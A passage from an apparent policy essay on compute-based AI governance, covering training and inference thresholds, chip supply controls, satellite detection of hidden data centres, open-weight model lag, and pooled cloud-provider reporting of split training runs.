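in 2026. A regulator could lower the threshold each year to keep up, but it would then cover more and more harmless models and small developers.

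Extra computing at inference has a similar effect, and *Beyond Training* notes that the EU threshold, the revoked US one and the UK's emerging code do not account for it. Goemans and colleagues cite a four-billion-parameter Qwen model that matched OpenAI's larger o3-mini when it could combine many attempts at an answer. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Software built around a model can also improve its performance, as can data its developer never had. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised datasets improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would.

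They also concede that the underlying model still sets limits. Most of the famous demonstrations, including Google's Big Sleep, which found a previously unknown software flaw, used models at or near the frontier. A training threshold may therefore still be a reasonable first filter for choosing which models to test, even though it can't show which are safe.

The objection is weaker against limits on access to chips, because inference needs chips too. Egan and Heim's proposed scheme and the November export rule both cover inference automatically. Neither can pick out a dangerous use that takes no more compute than ordinary ones, and Goemans and colleagues doubt that misuse would always take enough inference for a cloud provider to notice.

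### Finding chips that nobody has declared

A falling threshold also makes a treaty harder to enforce, because a violation takes fewer chips. *How to Catch a GPU*, which Koopmanschap and Barten published in July 2026, examines which parts of enforcement would still work as the threshold falls. They divide the work into watching the sites inspectors know about, making sure new chips go only to those sites, and finding existing chips that their owners have hidden.

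They argue that known sites can be monitored at any threshold. Inspectors monitor each chip individually and can cut the power as a last resort, so it makes little difference whether a violation takes a million chips or a thousand. A lower threshold does make monitoring more expensive, because more companies are able to break the rules.

Controls on new chips also remain effective because few companies can make them. TSMC makes most advanced chips and dominates the packaging that joins their parts, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need. Governments could track every chip from the factory onwards and, in the worst case, halt production. If the threshold fell far enough, someone might build a small secret factory, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect it to be easier to find than a secret data centre.

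Hidden chips are the weak point because smaller sites leave less evidence. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is easy to see from above. In one open study, a satellite-image classifier found every data centre above that size and missed all four smaller ones. Smaller sites look more like ordinary commercial buildings, and there are many more places to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Smaller sites also employ fewer people who might report them.

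Whether a 10-megawatt detection limit is good enough depends on what the treaty forbids. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 10,000 H100-equivalents perform about

10,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 = 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second.

The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed set their bans at between 10<sup>24</sup> and 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. A site of this size would reach the lowest limit in three days and 10<sup>25</sup>, the limit in the proposed Compute Pause Button, in 29 days. It would take about eight years to reach the highest limit, and by then its model would be badly out of date. Satellites could therefore do much to support a treaty with a high limit, but not one with a low limit.

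Deliberate concealment makes detection harder, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't think inspectors could rule out a hidden site of even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Ownership records give a rough upper bound on how many chips could be hidden. They expect that further work could trace most of the 4.5 million chips not yet traced to particular companies, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

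They are optimistic about the other two tasks, but they consider only whether enforcement is technically possible, not whether China and the United States would accept each other's inspectors. They also leave out consumer graphics cards. The detection limit comes from a single study based on public information, and intelligence agencies may well do better.

### Large clusters and the value of delay

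Supporters of access-layer enforcement reply that the most important activity can't easily move elsewhere. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) puts the power demand of the largest training runs at well above 100 megawatts, enough for about 80,000 households, and cites projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Current demand is already over ten times the size at which satellites can reliably find a data centre, and very few companies can supply a site that large.

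This reply depends on the worst dangers appearing first in the newest and largest models, and on training continuing to need many chips in one place. It doesn't address people who run or adapt a finished open-weight model, which takes only one server.

For those models, supporters can argue that delay itself is valuable. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April 2026, so they could start repairing software before attackers had a comparable model. If open models lag by AISI's figure of four to seven months, one would catch up between August and November. It might take longer, because AISI considers Mythos Preview one of the biggest jumps in hacking ability it has seen.

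A lag of a few months helps only if defenders use the time and can fix the danger. A company can patch its software in that time, but a government can't develop and distribute a vaccine against every pathogen that a model might help someone design. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that the shrinking lag leaves defenders less time to prepare.

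Gates also may not cause the whole lag. Open-weight developers may trail simply because they have fewer chips. A gate adds delay when it keeps a dangerous model from attackers who would otherwise have used it on its release day, or when it stops competitors from copying the model through its answers.

### Work divided among several providers

Heim and colleagues thought a job would be easy to detect if it were split up within one cloud company, which has all the records, but hard to detect if it were split across several. Seferis and Fist argued in 2025 that providers could solve this problem by pooling what they know.

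Each provider would record the computing, speed and network traffic of every large job and report them under a customer identifier. A central body would add up the computing used by each customer's successive jobs and by any simultaneous jobs that exchanged a lot of data. If the total passed the legal limit, the customer would face an inspection. For a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest examining jobs as small as 10<sup>24</sup>, so that the parts of a divided run are still counted.

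The plan rests on five assumptions, some of which hold better than others:

| Assumption | How it stands in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Fewer than ten providers can host frontier training | Plausible for the largest runs, though smaller companies own many chips |
| Providers can record what each job uses | They already collect most of the readings for maintenance |
| Providers know who their customers are | Weak, since the US identity rule is unfinished and shell companies remain a problem |
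| Providers share their records | Mostly untested, and privacy and antitrust law stand in the way |
| Developers want a model within about 18 months | True while competition is fast, less certain under a treaty that slows everyone |

The last assumption matters because Seferis and Fist don't expect to make secret training impossible. They would count it as success if secret training took three years or more, since rivals would have moved ahead by then. If a treaty held those rivals back, a model that took three years to train might still be near the frontier when it was finished.

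Rahman and Tajdari point out that customers could defeat pooling by disguising training. Seferis and Fist partly avoid this problem with a deliberately crude test that treats any undeclared job as possible training if it is big, fast or closely connected enough, whatever it looks like.

The test would raise many false alarms. A thousand chips running for a month perform about 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so it would flag any company that ran a moderately popular chatbot on that scale. Seferis and Fist think unnecessary inspections are tolerable because so few companies can afford to train frontier models. But far more can afford a thousand chips, and the central body would need a quick way to clear them.

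Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their method would fail if developers learned to train frontier models in parts that barely communicate. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, reports that the largest published low-communication training run used 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, about a twentieth of the EU's threshold. But Rahman warns that the enforcement gap is growing and recommends chip registries and whistleblower programmes to help close it.

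Pooling also covers only the providers that take part. Seferis and Fist see the main obstacle as political, because the United States, the EU and China would have to agree on a common procedure and a body to run it. American providers could start without the others, but they would have no record of any part of a job that ran on a Chinese cloud.
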